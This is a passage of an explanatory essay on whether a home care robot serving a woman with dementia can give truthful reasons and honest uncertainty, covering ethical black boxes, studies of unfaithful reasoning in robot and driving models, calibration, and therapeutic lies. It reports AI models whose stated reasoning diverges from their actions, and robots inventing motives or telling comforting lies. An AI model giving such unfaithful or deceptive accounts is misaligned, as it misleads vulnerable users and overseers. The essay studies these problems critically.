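Wang and colleagues' belief-desire-intention robot can most easily give the real reason for its action, because it chooses its plans from a list that people can read. Each plan has a trigger, a set of conditions for using it, and a series of steps. When the robot drives to the dishwasher without the cups, Wang and colleagues' program collects the conditions attached to the current plan and to any larger plan it belongs to, then looks for the next step that will change one of them. The result is a belief that the dishwasher door is closed and an intention to open it.

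The reason is faithful because the software used those same conditions to choose the plan. In Ms Hall's kitchen, the conditions might be that the record shows the dose as taken and that the box is on the table. Putting the box in the cupboard is the next step that changes either condition. The program would therefore have the information to say, "My record showed your dose as taken, so I'm putting the box away."

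But it would have no information about the lid, because the planner receives only the belief "dose taken". Unless the robot attaches a source to each belief, it will tell Ms Hall its real reason but not the weak inference behind it.

A planner also can't explain what happens within a step of its plan. If a neural network controls the arm and the arm knocks over a glass on the way to the cupboard, the plan contains no reason for that. Wang and colleagues have so far built only a software prototype of their system, so nobody has seen how often a physical robot would have this problem.

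The robot can also introduce errors when it puts the explanation into words. A fixed template adds nothing to the belief and the step it receives, but a language model that rewrites them in a friendlier style might add a motive that isn't in the plan, such as concern for Ms Hall's heart.

### The ethical black box

A robot without readable plans can still keep records that people can use to reconstruct what happened. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* goes further and proposes that the law require one. Robohub's *a draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022) describes working models for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

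*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) says the device should store sensor readings, the position the robot commanded for each motor, the position the motor reached, and the robot's decisions, "ideally with the reasons for those decisions". Comparing the commanded and actual positions could show whether the robot meant to put Ms Hall's box on the floor or dropped it. The device also stores the text of the robot's replies, so an investigator could compare what the robot told her with what it had decided.

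But the draft requires very little of this. Each operational record must contain the time and a checksum (a code for detecting corrupted data), but the decision, its reason, camera images and sound are all optional. A maker could therefore comply without recording a reason. The draft also has no dedicated field for the robot's confidence or for a remote operator taking control, though makers can define their own fields. It does require the box to hold the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, which would help Ms Hall directly.

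When its memory is full, the black box overwrites the oldest records. This works for an accident that somebody notices at once. But if Ms Hall's son discovers in June that she has been missing doses since March, the records from the first mornings may be gone.

Winfield and colleagues also want the box to help a robot answer the question "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge in a footnote that this conflicts with their design. Data should flow only from the robot into the box, so that the recorder can never affect the robot's behaviour, but a robot that consults the box to answer a question is taking data out. Makers could avoid this conflict by keeping an ordinary log for the robot to read when Ms Hall asks and a sealed copy for investigators. Any difference between the two would be worth investigating.

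Even a complete log of events records only their order. "Lid opened, dose marked as taken, box moved" suggests a cause, but the 8.30 example shows that a plausible sequence can hide a second instruction. To establish the cause, the log must also include either the rule that triggered the action or enough of the robot's inputs and settings for an engineer to replay the decision with one of them changed.

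### Staged accidents

People also have to interpret the log, and Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, rehearsed this with staged accidents. The team planned three, involving an assisted-living robot, a toy robot and a driverless car. In April 2022 it ran a pilot at Bristol Robotics Laboratory with Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, as a care robot, to prepare for a full exercise planned for that summer. The researchers wanted to learn how to investigate such accidents, how the black box could help, and how much of people's interaction with a robot it needs to record.

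*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024) describes another exercise, in which volunteers acted out an accident, one of them wearing a robot that supports the upper body. Other volunteers then interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, and compared their accounts with the black-box data. They had to work out what happened, why, and how to stop it happening again.

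The project's *project information* page states that the team does not expect the black box to supply "the answer". In Ms Hall's case, the tablets in the compartment are better evidence than the log or her memory, and somebody has to look at them before anyone refills the compartment.

These exercises rehearse a procedure with volunteers playing parts, so they do not show how well investigators would do when the main witness has dementia and the maker's lawyers are present. They also take days to organise, so they suit a fall or a run of missed doses. But Ms Hall's question at 8.10 needs an answer the robot can draw from its log by itself.

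### When a neural network supplies the reason

A vision-language-action model has no list of plans to consult. If a separate language model generates an answer from the log after the robot has moved, that answer can't have caused the movement. It might still be correct, but only if something in the log supports it.

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they move and then use that text when they choose the movement. This looks more promising, and engineers can test it directly by editing the text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of one model on ten simulated tabletop tasks. The model normally succeeded 97.3% of the time. Changing which objects its reasoning named, while leaving the person's instruction alone, lowered success to 76.5%. With a wrong instruction, the model succeeded only 11.5% of the time, but giving it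 the correct reasoning raised that to 59.3%.

The written reasoning therefore affected what the simulated robot did, but it wasn't the only influence, because the robot still completed about three-quarters of its tasks when its reasoning named the wrong things. The lower success rate doesn't show that the robot was following the altered text, since it might have just been confused. Trinh and colleagues watched five of the altered runs. Two failed, and in both the robot acted on the object that the altered text named.

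The strength of the link between a model's reasoning and its action varies between models. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model called GraspVLA received an instruction that didn't match its reasoning. It carried out the task in its reasoning 94% of the time and never the one in the instruction. A maker therefore has to run its own test on the model it sells.

A robot whose model writes no reasoning can still give the obvious answer, "Because you asked me to," but even this can be false. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions to two leading models at 10,000 moments from recorded tasks and measured how the predicted movements changed. Reversing a direction, such as left to right, had a large effect, but naming an object that was not in the scene had comparatively little. They consider this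 consistent with Grant and colleagues' finding that such models, once fine-tuned, rely almost entirely on visual input.

If Ms Hall asks for her blue cup and the robot brings it, her request may have mattered less than the cup being the only thing within reach. The study doesn't prove that this would happen in her kitchen, because its instructions were short and formulaic and its scenes often made the task obvious. But it is a reason to doubt the robot's explanation, "because you asked me to", until the maker has checked what the robot does when she asks for something else.

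### Plausible reasoning in a driving model

The most detailed recent study of this problem, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), is about cars. It distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. A model can have one without the other. For example, writing out a few sentences might help it drive better even if they don't describe what determined its path.

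The researchers first had a human annotator compare how a model reasoned about 200 driving scenes before and after a round of reinforcement learning. The annotator judged whether the two accounts really differed and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then compared the path each version chose with an expert driver's. Steering improved most reliably when the later version's reasoning was better. But the later version often chose a better path even when its reasoning was no better or was worse, so good driving was weak evidence that the explanation was sound.

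Foutter and colleagues defined faithfulness by what a model does when someone changes the manoeuvre it has named. The driving model they studied describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then produces a path. If someone overwrites "keep in lane" with "turn right", a faithful model must turn right. The camera image must not be able to bypass the edited text and keep the vehicle in the lane.

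Running that test on every decision is impractical during training, so they used a substitute that needs only the finished account. It checks five pairs of steps and gives each pair a 1 if the two fit together and a 0 if they don't. The consistency score is the product of the five:

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

A single 0 makes the whole score 0. The table applies the five checks to the pill box.

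| Pair in the driving study | Equivalent for the pill box | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Camera view and scene description | The sensor reading fits "the lid opened" | 1 |
| Scene description and justification | "The lid opened" supports "she has taken her tablets" | 0 |
| Justification and manoeuvre | "She has taken her tablets" supports "put the box away" | 1 |
| Manoeuvre and path | "Put the box away" fits the arm's movement to the cupboard | 1 |
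| Justification and path | The arm's movement makes sense if she has taken her tablets | 1 |

The robot scores 0 because an open lid doesn't show that anyone swallowed a tablet.

A perfect score doesn't prove that the model's account is faithful, because the model could write a description, a justification and a manoeuvre that fit together while working out its path directly from the camera image. The account would then have no influence on the car. But Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model must get a perfect score. They argue that if each step really comes from the one before, each pair will fit together and every check will return a 1. A lower score therefore shows that the account is unfaithful.

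That proof assumes that when one step produces the next, the two also make sense together. But if the robot concluded from the pill box's open lid that Ms Hall had taken her tablets, its account is faithful and still scores 0, because the inference is bad. This may not matter much when training a car, since nobody wants bad inferences there either. Ms Hall, however, most needs to hear the real reason when it is a poor one, and a robot that learned to produce only sensible accounts might hide it from her.

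To apply the checks at scale, the researchers trained a critic called Pinocchio, a model that estimates whether each pair is consistent. They trained it on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 accounts, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators between 87% and 95% of the time, depending on the pair. Pinocchio matched Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 87% on 250 new examples. It was least accurate on the first two pairs in the chain, including the one that fails for Ms Hall.

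The researchers then used the critic's scores as a reward while training a driving model. They compared this model with models trained in other ways by testing them all on about 20,000 German scenes.

| How the model was trained | Accounts judged consistent | Average distance from the expert's path |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Rewarded for driving accuracy only | 43.4% | 4.17 |
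| Rewarded for matching an expert's reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Rewarded for accuracy and Pinocchio's score | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio's model gave the most consistent accounts, though nearly four in ten were still judged inconsistent. It drove slightly less accurately than the model trained only for accuracy. Gemini supplied the labels used to train the critic and also judged these final results, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what Gemini accepts.

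In a final experiment, the researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The accuracy-only model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up, while Pinocchio's model braked. Pinocchio's model recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for a leading driving model. These percentages amount to about five scenes and three scenes, too few to support a firm conclusion.

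Foutter and colleagues tested only driving, and only on recorded scenes, where the car's choice could not affect what happened next. Their percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often a home robot would misreport why it moved a pill box. But the warning that a sensible account can accompany a good action without one producing the other also applies to home robots.

### Signals from inside the model

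Researchers are also trying to get evidence from a model without relying on the text it generates. In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model to output three things while it works: its progress through the task, the movements that lead to the next milestone, and its uncertainty about its current movement. On seven real tasks, the progress estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with actual progress. Sudden rises in uncertainty gave an average of 1.54 seconds' warning before a failure, at a setting that caused false alarms in 10% of successful runs.

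A robot with these signals could truthfully report that its movements had become unreliable just before it dropped Ms Hall's box. But the signals measure only uncertainty about movement. A robot can be quite sure of its grip on a box it should have left alone, and the signals wouldn't show that Ms Hall hadn't taken her tablets.

A signal also isn't a cause just because the model produces it. Lou and colleagues designed the milestone prediction to guide the robot's movements, but on four of the seven tasks they used a version that did not pass the prediction to the part of the model that generates movements. In that version, "I was about to close the gripper" would describe a prediction made alongside the movement. They note that finding causes requires intervention experiments, and they leave tests of faithfulness to future work.

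In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify which parts of a scene a model's chosen movement depends on by altering the camera image. They blur random patches of the image 100 times and measure how much the movement changes. In simulation, the one model they tested succeeded less often on tasks where it relied more on irrelevant background. The correlation was −0.77, the strongest of the five settings they tried.

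An engineer could use this to find out that a robot was reacting to the pattern on Ms Hall's tablecloth. It would not help her at 8.10, because each analysis takes about five seconds, compared with less than a tenth of a second for an ordinary decision. Analysing every decision in a five-second reach would take over five minutes. The result is also a map of the picture and does not show any belief about her tablets. Zhang and colleagues caution that the scores do not prove that a model's reasoning is correct.

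Looking deeper into the network brings back the problem of backups. Ko simulates a robot that drives at one metre per second towards a person two metres away. One component detects the person and sends a braking signal, but a second blocks the brakes while the robot has a task to finish. A third speeds the robot up whenever it falls below its target speed. After 1.7 seconds, the robot is within 30 centimetres of the person.

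The component that blocks the brakes is at fault, but switching it off for a single moment delays the near-collision by only a tenth of a second. When Ko switches it off throughout, the robot still gets too close after 3.3 seconds, because the third component keeps pushing it forward. The robot stays clear only when Ko also keeps the third component idle, as it was in the original run. An engineer who looked only for signs that the robot had detected the person would find them, but still wouldn't know why it didn't brake.

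Ko reviewed six families of methods for inspecting robot models and found that none reliably identifies the cause of a single failure. The toy robot has three components, while a real model has millions of internal features to search. Ko reports no experiments on real robots, so it is not yet known whether the proposed approach can work at that scale.

### What a home robot can back up today

For now, a home robot can give real reasons for decisions it makes by following explicit rules or plans, as long as it logs them. When a neural network chooses its movements, the robot can usually report what happened but not why.

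| What the robot might tell Ms Hall | What would back it up | Should it make the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "The lid opened at 8.05" | A time-stamped sensor reading | Yes |
| "I didn't see you take any" | Images, or a record that the camera was working and pointed at her | Yes, if it could have seen her |
| "I thought you had taken them, so I put the box away" | The stored dose record and the rule that used it | Yes, if that rule made the decision |
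| "Your son changed the schedule yesterday" | A log entry showing the change and the account used | Yes, if only he uses that account |
| "Someone at the company was steering me" | A record of who was in control | Yes |
| "I brought the blue cup because you asked for it" | Her logged request, and tests showing that requests change what the robot brings | Only that she asked, until the maker has run the tests |
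| "I held the box by its lid because that's safer" | Usually nothing, if a neural network chose the grip | No |
| "You have taken your tablets" | Nothing in this log | No |
| "I was worried about you" | Nothing | No |

A robot can fairly say "I thought" to mean "my record showed" if it has such a record and acted on it. But if the robot was controlled by a neural network and simply picked up the box after detecting it open on the table, it had no stored belief about her tablets, and "I thought" would be made up. The robot should then report what it did and admit that it can't determine why.

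The robot also can't replay the morning in a simulator while Ms Hall waits. The maker has to do this testing before selling the robot, by changing the dose record, the schedule and the user's requests, first one at a time and then in combination, to see which ones change the robot's behaviour. The robot can then use the word "because" only for the kinds of decision that passed these tests.

A mixed design is preferable for anything that affects someone's medicine. A written rule decides whether to move the pill box, and a neural network works out how to pick it up. If Ms Hall asks why her tablets are gone, the robot can give her the rule and the reading that triggered it. If she asks why it put the box in the cupboard upside down, it may only be able to confirm that it did and correct the mistake.

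## What should the robot say when it is unsure, or when the truth would distress?

Even a robot that logs every decision may not know whether Ms Hall has taken her tablets, and telling her so could frighten her. At other times the robot can fully support its answer, but it will upset her, and a kind carer might tell her something else. The robot's makers have to decide in advance what it will say in each situation.

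### Three kinds of doubt

The robot may be unsure of the facts, of what the user wants, or of its own reason for acting. If it is unsure whether Ms Hall has taken her tablets, it can tell her what it observed and help her look in the box.

More facts won't help if the robot doesn't know what she wants. She may want the box back or reassurance that she won't miss a dose, as well as a reason. The robot could ask which she means, but that gives someone with dementia another question to deal with. It can meet all three needs by bringing the box back while it answers.

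A robot is unsure of its own reason mainly when a neural network chose the movement, because any reason it gave might be invented. "I put the box in the cupboard, but I can't tell you why" is unsettling to hear but useful, because the user's son can report it to the maker, who might never learn of the fault if the robot made up a reason.

A bare "I'm not sure" could refer to any of these doubts, so the robot has to say which one it means. Ms Hall can look in the box if the doubt is about her tablets, but she can't do anything about a fault in the software.

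### What an open lid is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that on 70% of mornings Ms Hall has taken her tablets by the time the robot checks. The sensor has registered the lid opening on 98% of those mornings. It has also registered an opening on 10% of the other mornings, because she sometimes opens the box just to look.

Over 1,000 mornings, she would take her tablets on 700, and the sensor would register an opening on 686 of those. It would also register an opening on 30 of the other 300. The chance that she has taken her tablets, given that the lid opened, is therefore:

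(0.7 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.10) = 0.686 / 0.716 ≈ 0.96

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The open lid raises the chance from 70% to about 96%.

The 96% figure depends on assumptions Ms Hall can't see. If she opens the box on half the mornings when she takes nothing, the chance that she took her tablets is only 82%. The calculation also ignores the camera. Suppose the camera normally detects nine in ten of the doses she takes, never mistakes anything else for a dose, and makes errors unrelated to the lid sensor's. Then its failure to detect a dose brings the chance back down to about 70%, almost cancelling out the evidence from the lid. If the camera was facing the wall, the figure stays at 96%.

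A user learns more from "The box opened at eight, but I did not see you take the tablets" than from "I'm 96% sure you took them". The first answer tells her what the robot based its conclusion on, so she can add something only she knows, such as that she opened the box to count the tablets. Unlike the percentage, it also tells her what the robot missed, which gives her a reason to look in the box.

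One weakness of the sentence is that it leaves out how strong the evidence is. She might think an open lid means very little, but on the first set of figures she has taken her tablets on about 23 of every 24 mornings when it opens. The robot still needs that number to decide what to do, even if it never says it aloud.

### Is 96% enough to act on?

On the same figures, Ms Hall would open the box without taking her tablets on about 11 mornings a year. If the robot put the box away after every opening, on those mornings it would remove medicine she still needed.

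Leaving the box on the table also carries a risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she takes a second dose if she has already had the first and the box is still there. The two choices then compare as follows:

| Chance that she has taken her tablets | Chance of a missed dose if the robot removes the box | Chance of a double dose if it leaves the box |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4% | 10% |
| 70% | 30% | 7% |

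If a missed dose and a double dose were equally harmful, the robot would do better to remove the box at 96% and leave it at 70%. But for some medicines a double dose is far more dangerous than a missed one, and for others the reverse is true. A pharmacist can judge which is worse for each medicine when someone sets the robot up.

But looking in the compartment would have been better than either. It would have settled most of the doubt, although an empty compartment doesn't prove that she swallowed the tablets. The robot should have looked before it moved the box, even at 96%, because looking takes a few seconds and a mistake could leave her without medicine.

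Sometimes a robot has no time to check. If Ms Hall seems to be falling, a robot built to steady people should put out its arm even if it is only 60% sure, because she could break a hip while it waits for better evidence. A smoke alarm likewise has to go off on fairly weak evidence. Taking away her belongings is rarely so urgent. If the robot would have to admit serious doubt when she later asked why it took them, it should usually have asked her first.

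### Percentages, words and "I'm not sure"

In the storyboard interviews, older people rated bare confidence scores lowest, so makers may prefer words such as "probably". But people read very different numbers into the same word, and Ms Hall and her son could disagree widely about what "probably" means. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, told some of 120 people taking statins that constipation was a "common" side effect and others that it affected 2.5% of patients. On average, the first group put the likelihood of constipation at 34% and the second at 8%.

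How a system phrases its doubt also affects what people do with its answer. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was sometimes wrong. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This gives some support for a robot saying "I didn't see you take any" rather than "It is unclear whether you took any". But the participants were online volunteers reading text, so the result may not hold for someone with a failing memory who hears the answer spoken.

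In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations increased people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. People's estimates were closer to the truth when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence. A robot that gave Ms Hall a full account of its sensors might make a wrong record more convincing.

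Makers also shouldn't rely on a language model to say how sure it is. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that models asked this mostly gave figures between 80% and 100% and were overconfident. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better. But a robot that has logged its sensor readings and has data on how often they mislead can calculate a figure, and the language model only has to put it into words.

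Sensors can also create too much confidence. In *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents*, Lee and Calvo (2026) discuss chatbots that interpret readings from watches and other wearable devices. They argue that people treat sensor data as objective, so a phrase like "the sensor says" gives a weak inference too much authority. This is a position paper with no user data.

They suggest that the system first describe the signal neutrally, then ask a short question before interpreting it. For example, instead of saying "you are stressed", it would say "heightened arousal detected" and ask whether the person had been exercising. Ms Hall might not remember whether she took her tablets, but the robot could look in the box with her instead of asking.

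Lee and Calvo also warn that numbers can alarm people, especially in alerts they didn't ask for, and propose that the system show less data when someone seems anxious. It makes sense to leave out a percentage for this reason, but it would be dangerous to leave out the fact that the tablets may still be in the box, because Ms Hall is most likely to be anxious on the mornings when she needs to know it.

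Doubt is most frightening when a user can do nothing about it. If the robot says only "You may not have taken your heart tablets," she hears of a danger but not how to settle the doubt, so it helps to offer a check, such as "Shall we look in the box?" The robot can also describe its own limits ("I didn't see you take them") instead of blaming her memory ("You may have forgotten"), since both lead to the same check.

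Too many hedges can confuse her as well. "I think I may have possibly put it away" makes her hold several extra words in mind and casts doubt on something the robot knows. The robot should say plainly that it moved the box and express doubt only about the tablets.

### How to score the robot's confidence

To find out whether the robot is well calibrated, someone has to compare its stated confidence with what was in the box. Engineers usually group the mornings by the confidence the robot gave. Suppose that it gave 95% on 60 mornings and was right on 54 of them, and gave 70% on another 40 and was right on 20. It was right 90% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, so its confidence was too high by 5 and 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error weights each gap by the share of mornings in the group:

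0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 percentage points

But a low calibration error doesn't make a robot useful. If Ms Hall takes her tablets on 70% of mornings, a robot that ignored the lid and said "70%" every day would be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, reveals this weakness. For each morning, an engineer takes the probability the robot gave, subtracts 1 if she had taken her tablets or 0 if she hadn't, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. The table uses the figures from the lid calculation.

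| What the robot reports | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% every morning | Yes | 0.210 |
| 100% every morning | No | 0.300 |
| 96% if the lid opened, 5% if it didn't | Yes | 0.042 |
| 100% if the lid opened, 0% if it didn't | No | 0.044 |

The last two robots have almost the same score. Yet on all 11 mornings a year when Ms Hall had opened the box and taken nothing, the last one would tell her it was certain. A rare error barely changes an average over many mornings, even when that error does most of the harm. Testers should also count how often the robot was certain and wrong.

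Testers can check the robot's words as they check numbers, by counting how often the tablets were gone on mornings when it said "almost certainly". One home produces too few of these mornings to judge quickly, so a maker would have to pool results from many homes. But a robot can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about one person who often fidgets with her pill box.

### Comforting lies in dementia care

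Sometimes the robot is sure of the answer, but the answer will hurt. A widow with dementia may ask when her husband will be home. If someone tells her he has died, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, forget, and ask again an hour later.

Many carers respond with a therapeutic lie, an untruth meant to relieve the person's distress. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia* cites earlier work in which more than 90% of carers said they occasionally lied to the person they looked after. Most of this research relies on what carers remember or admit. Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, instead watched staff on two hospital wards in north-east England for people with moderate to severe dementia. Over 338 hours, they recorded 250 untruths told by 63 members of staff.

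They counted anything short of the whole truth, so the total includes jokes that nobody believed, such as a care assistant calling the women in the lounge "young ladies". They sorted the untruths into six kinds:

| Kind | Example from the wards |
|---|---|
| Blatant lie | A care assistant tells a patient looking for his mother that she is at home and fine |
| Avoidance or delay | A nurse promises to let a patient know as soon as she comes across his wife, who has died |
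| Going along | A patient expects a visit from a barrister friend, and a care assistant offers to make him tea |
| Prop | Staff hand fake money to a man who is angrily demanding his own |
| Familiarity | Staff call a former ship's engineer "Boss" |
| Banter | A nurse answers a patient's goodbye with "See you later alligator" |

Blatant lies were the most common kind, and staff had planned none of them. Several were about medicine. One nurse called paracetamol "a little drink", and the patient took it. Another told a patient that her daughter had rung to say she must have her tablets, but the patient later spat them out. Two nurses told an agitated man that the doctor insisted he take his tablets, and one claimed to have had hers already, but he refused them all.

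Murray and colleagues conclude that a lie's success depends less on its content than on whether the staff member sincerely wants to help and acknowledges what the patient feels. But they mostly judged success by whether the patient calmed down or cooperated, so a lie could count as successful even if it left the patient's problem unsolved. One pharmacist told a patient who had said "I need some help" that he would be back in two minutes, then left the ward, and nobody recorded what help the patient needed.

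Defenders of therapeutic lies argue that a falsehood that spares someone pointless grief may be in their best interests, and that repeating a truth they can't retain may do them nothing but harm. For *To Lie or Not to Lie*, Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020) held focus groups with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected deliberate lying with the intention to deceive, but they accepted a "good" or "white" lie in some circumstances.

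Critics object to lying on principle. Kant ruled it out whatever the consequences, and Kitwood counted deception among the habits that undermine the personhood of people with dementia. *The use of therapeutic untruths by learning disability nursing students* reports that opponents see such untruths as a betrayal of trust or even a form of abuse. Lying can also hide a problem with a patient's care. *Therapeutic lying*, a survey of Brazilian speech and language therapists, lists refusal of food or medicine among their reasons for lying. But a patient may have a good reason to refuse tablets, such as a side effect, and a lie that persuades them to take the tablets keeps anyone from finding out.

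Much guidance falls between these positions. Murray and colleagues report that an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, recommended starting from the truth and lying only as a last resort. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser similarly ranks responses from distraction, the mildest, to outright lies, which she considers justified only when they are needed to protect someone from harm.

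The case for letting a robot lie as a last resort is weak. A nurse who lies can watch the patient's face and change course, and in Murray and colleagues' findings, a lie's success depended mostly on sincere concern, which a robot doesn't have. If a maker programs a comforting lie, its robots will also repeat it in every home, including those where it does harm.

### When the robot itself is the pretence

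Researchers know more about false beliefs about what a robot is than about false reasons for what it did. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies with 558 participants with dementia. Most of the robots resembled animals, and several could purr, blink or seem to breathe. People asked what the robots ate and whether they were in pain, and one woman apparently checked a crying baby robot's nappy.

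Thirteen of the studies described how staff, relatives or researchers talked about the robot while people were using it, and some included more than one approach. In eight, they explained truthfully what it was. In five, they kept up the illusion that it was alive. In three, they used the robot to get someone to do something, for instance by telling a resident that the cat was waiting for her to get up. In two, they redirected the conversation when asked what the robot was. None of the studies reported telling participants the truth afterwards.

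The review can't establish which features deceive people. Some participants knew they were playing, and others changed their minds from day to day. One participant told a robot seal that he loved it and then pointed out its batteries. Wang, Perugia and colleagues argue that pretence becomes a problem when the person has not knowingly joined in. They recommend that staff introduce a robot by describing what it can do. In their view, staff may go along with a person's mistaken belief but shouldn't actively encourage it.

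Staff often find that line hard to hold. Persson, Thunman and colleagues (2024) saw this in five Swedish dementia homes, as they report in *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*. A resident called Elisabeth looked at a robot cat and asked, "Is it alive?" The care worker didn't answer and let her explore it. When Elisabeth asked whether it peed indoors, the worker said that "he" didn't, and later that "he" didn't eat any food. Both replies were true and dealt with her worries, but calling the cat "he" and leaving her first question unanswered helped her treat it as real.

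Another worker did tell a resident, Dora, that her cat was a robot. Dora later noticed something odd about its ears and suggested taking it to a vet, and the worker played along. When Dora realised the cat was not real, she asked, "why are you tricking me?" The researchers heard this second-hand from one of the worker's colleagues. If the account is accurate, telling Dora the truth at the start did not protect her trust once the worker had gone along with her mistake.

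Going along with a resident's mistaken belief can also put them at physical risk. For *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023) interviewed 22 staff and managers in eight Irish nursing homes. Most supported treating the robots as real animals if a resident believed they were, though only seven of the 22 had used one with residents. One interviewee described a woman who kept getting up to fetch milk for her cat, although she couldn't walk safely on her own, and who became irritated when staff stopped her.

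Staff sometimes found a way to ease a resident's worry without lying. In one of the Swedish homes, a woman worried that her meowing robot cat was hungry or in pain, so staff switched off its sound. She went on stroking it and was content.

### Would people accept a lie from a care robot?

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) surveyed 498 adults online, with a mean age of 37. Each read one of three stories and rated the robot's behaviour from −100 (disapproval) to +100 (approval).

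| What the robot did | Mean approval | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Told Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her dead husband would be home soon | +22.7 | 93 of 169 |
| Cleaned a holiday home while secretly filming the guest | −74.6 | 117 of 161 |
| Complained to a colleague about soreness it couldn't feel | −39.3 | 92 of 166 |

On average, participants approved of the lie to Maria, though most considered it deceptive. When asked to justify it, 64 mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings, while 10 thought nothing could justify it. Individual ratings varied widely, so there was a good deal of disapproval despite the favorable average.

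The story also left the robot few alternatives. Maria would probably ask again if the robot ignored her, and it couldn't consult her doctor every time. The story didn't include the option of inviting her to talk about her husband, or describe what she did after hearing that he was on his way. She might have forgotten the reply at once, or waited by the door all evening.

Older people seem less comfortable when they imagine themselves as the person deceived. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, surveyed 825 American adults with a mean age of 64. They asked respondents how they would feel if they had dementia and their main carer let them believe that an artificial companion was human. Just over 69% said they would be uncomfortable. Among those aged 65 and over, 49% said they would be very uncomfortable, compared with 36% of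 younger people.

One survey asked about a lasting belief that a machine is a person, which goes further than the single reply about a husband in the other. Almost all of Berridge and colleagues' respondents were white, and most were confident with computers. About a quarter reported memory problems, which made no clear difference to their comfort with deception, but the researchers did not look for people who already had dementia. No study here tested a lie that hid a robot's own mistake. The harmless-sounding "I was tidying the table" would hide one, so it has less in common with the lie to Maria than it seems.

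"I was worried about you" is a different sort of falsehood, because it claims a feeling the robot lacks. Makers may hope it will make people warm to the robot. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020), 14 older adults without dementia took part in eight sessions with a robot. Whether it displayed emotions made no apparent difference to how much they accepted it or became attached to it. The group was too small to rule out an effect, but the result gives makers no reason to add fake worry to an answer about tablets.

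### The honesty rules of AI developers

A robot that uses a general-purpose language model to compose its answers may also be subject to the model developer's rules on honesty. The strictest are in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes the central passage, under which Claude "should basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone". This rule should work much like the document's absolute prohibitions, although it is not one of them.

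The honesty rule also covers white lies. Claude may choose what to emphasise and put it compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead. Under the constitution, Claude should also express calibrated confidence, one of several parts of honesty that Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. A business that builds a product on Claude cannot switch these rules off, so on paper Ms Hall's son could not have the robot tell her it was tidying.

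*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec ranks its rules by who can override them. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Do not lie" among the user-level rules in the February 2025 edition, so the rule applies by default, but a user or a developer can override it with an explicit instruction.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) commits the company not to let customisation override any rule above the lowest rank, unless the law requires it. It encourages but doesn't require businesses that build on the company's models to follow the same principles. It says this is because the principles may not make sense in every case, and users can always turn to OpenAI's own products for a transparent experience. That alternative is little help to Ms Hall, because no other product can tell her why this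 robot moved her box.

The difference matters most when a family asks for a comforting lie. Under Anthropic's rule, the model would decline and say something kind and true instead. Under OpenAI's ranking, an explicit instruction might permit the lie, subject to the company's other rules on harm and manipulation. Someone who believes in therapeutic lying would probably prefer OpenAI's approach, since a strict rule can't make an exception for a widow who is inconsolable every evening. But the strict rule protects people whose families or care homes care more about avoiding trouble than about telling the truth, and a person with dementia would struggle to find out whether that is true of her own family.

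Both documents describe what the developers want from their models, which may differ from what the models do. They also cover only what the model says. Neither document applies if the robot's maker uses a fixed template or its own model.

### Four ways to soften an answer

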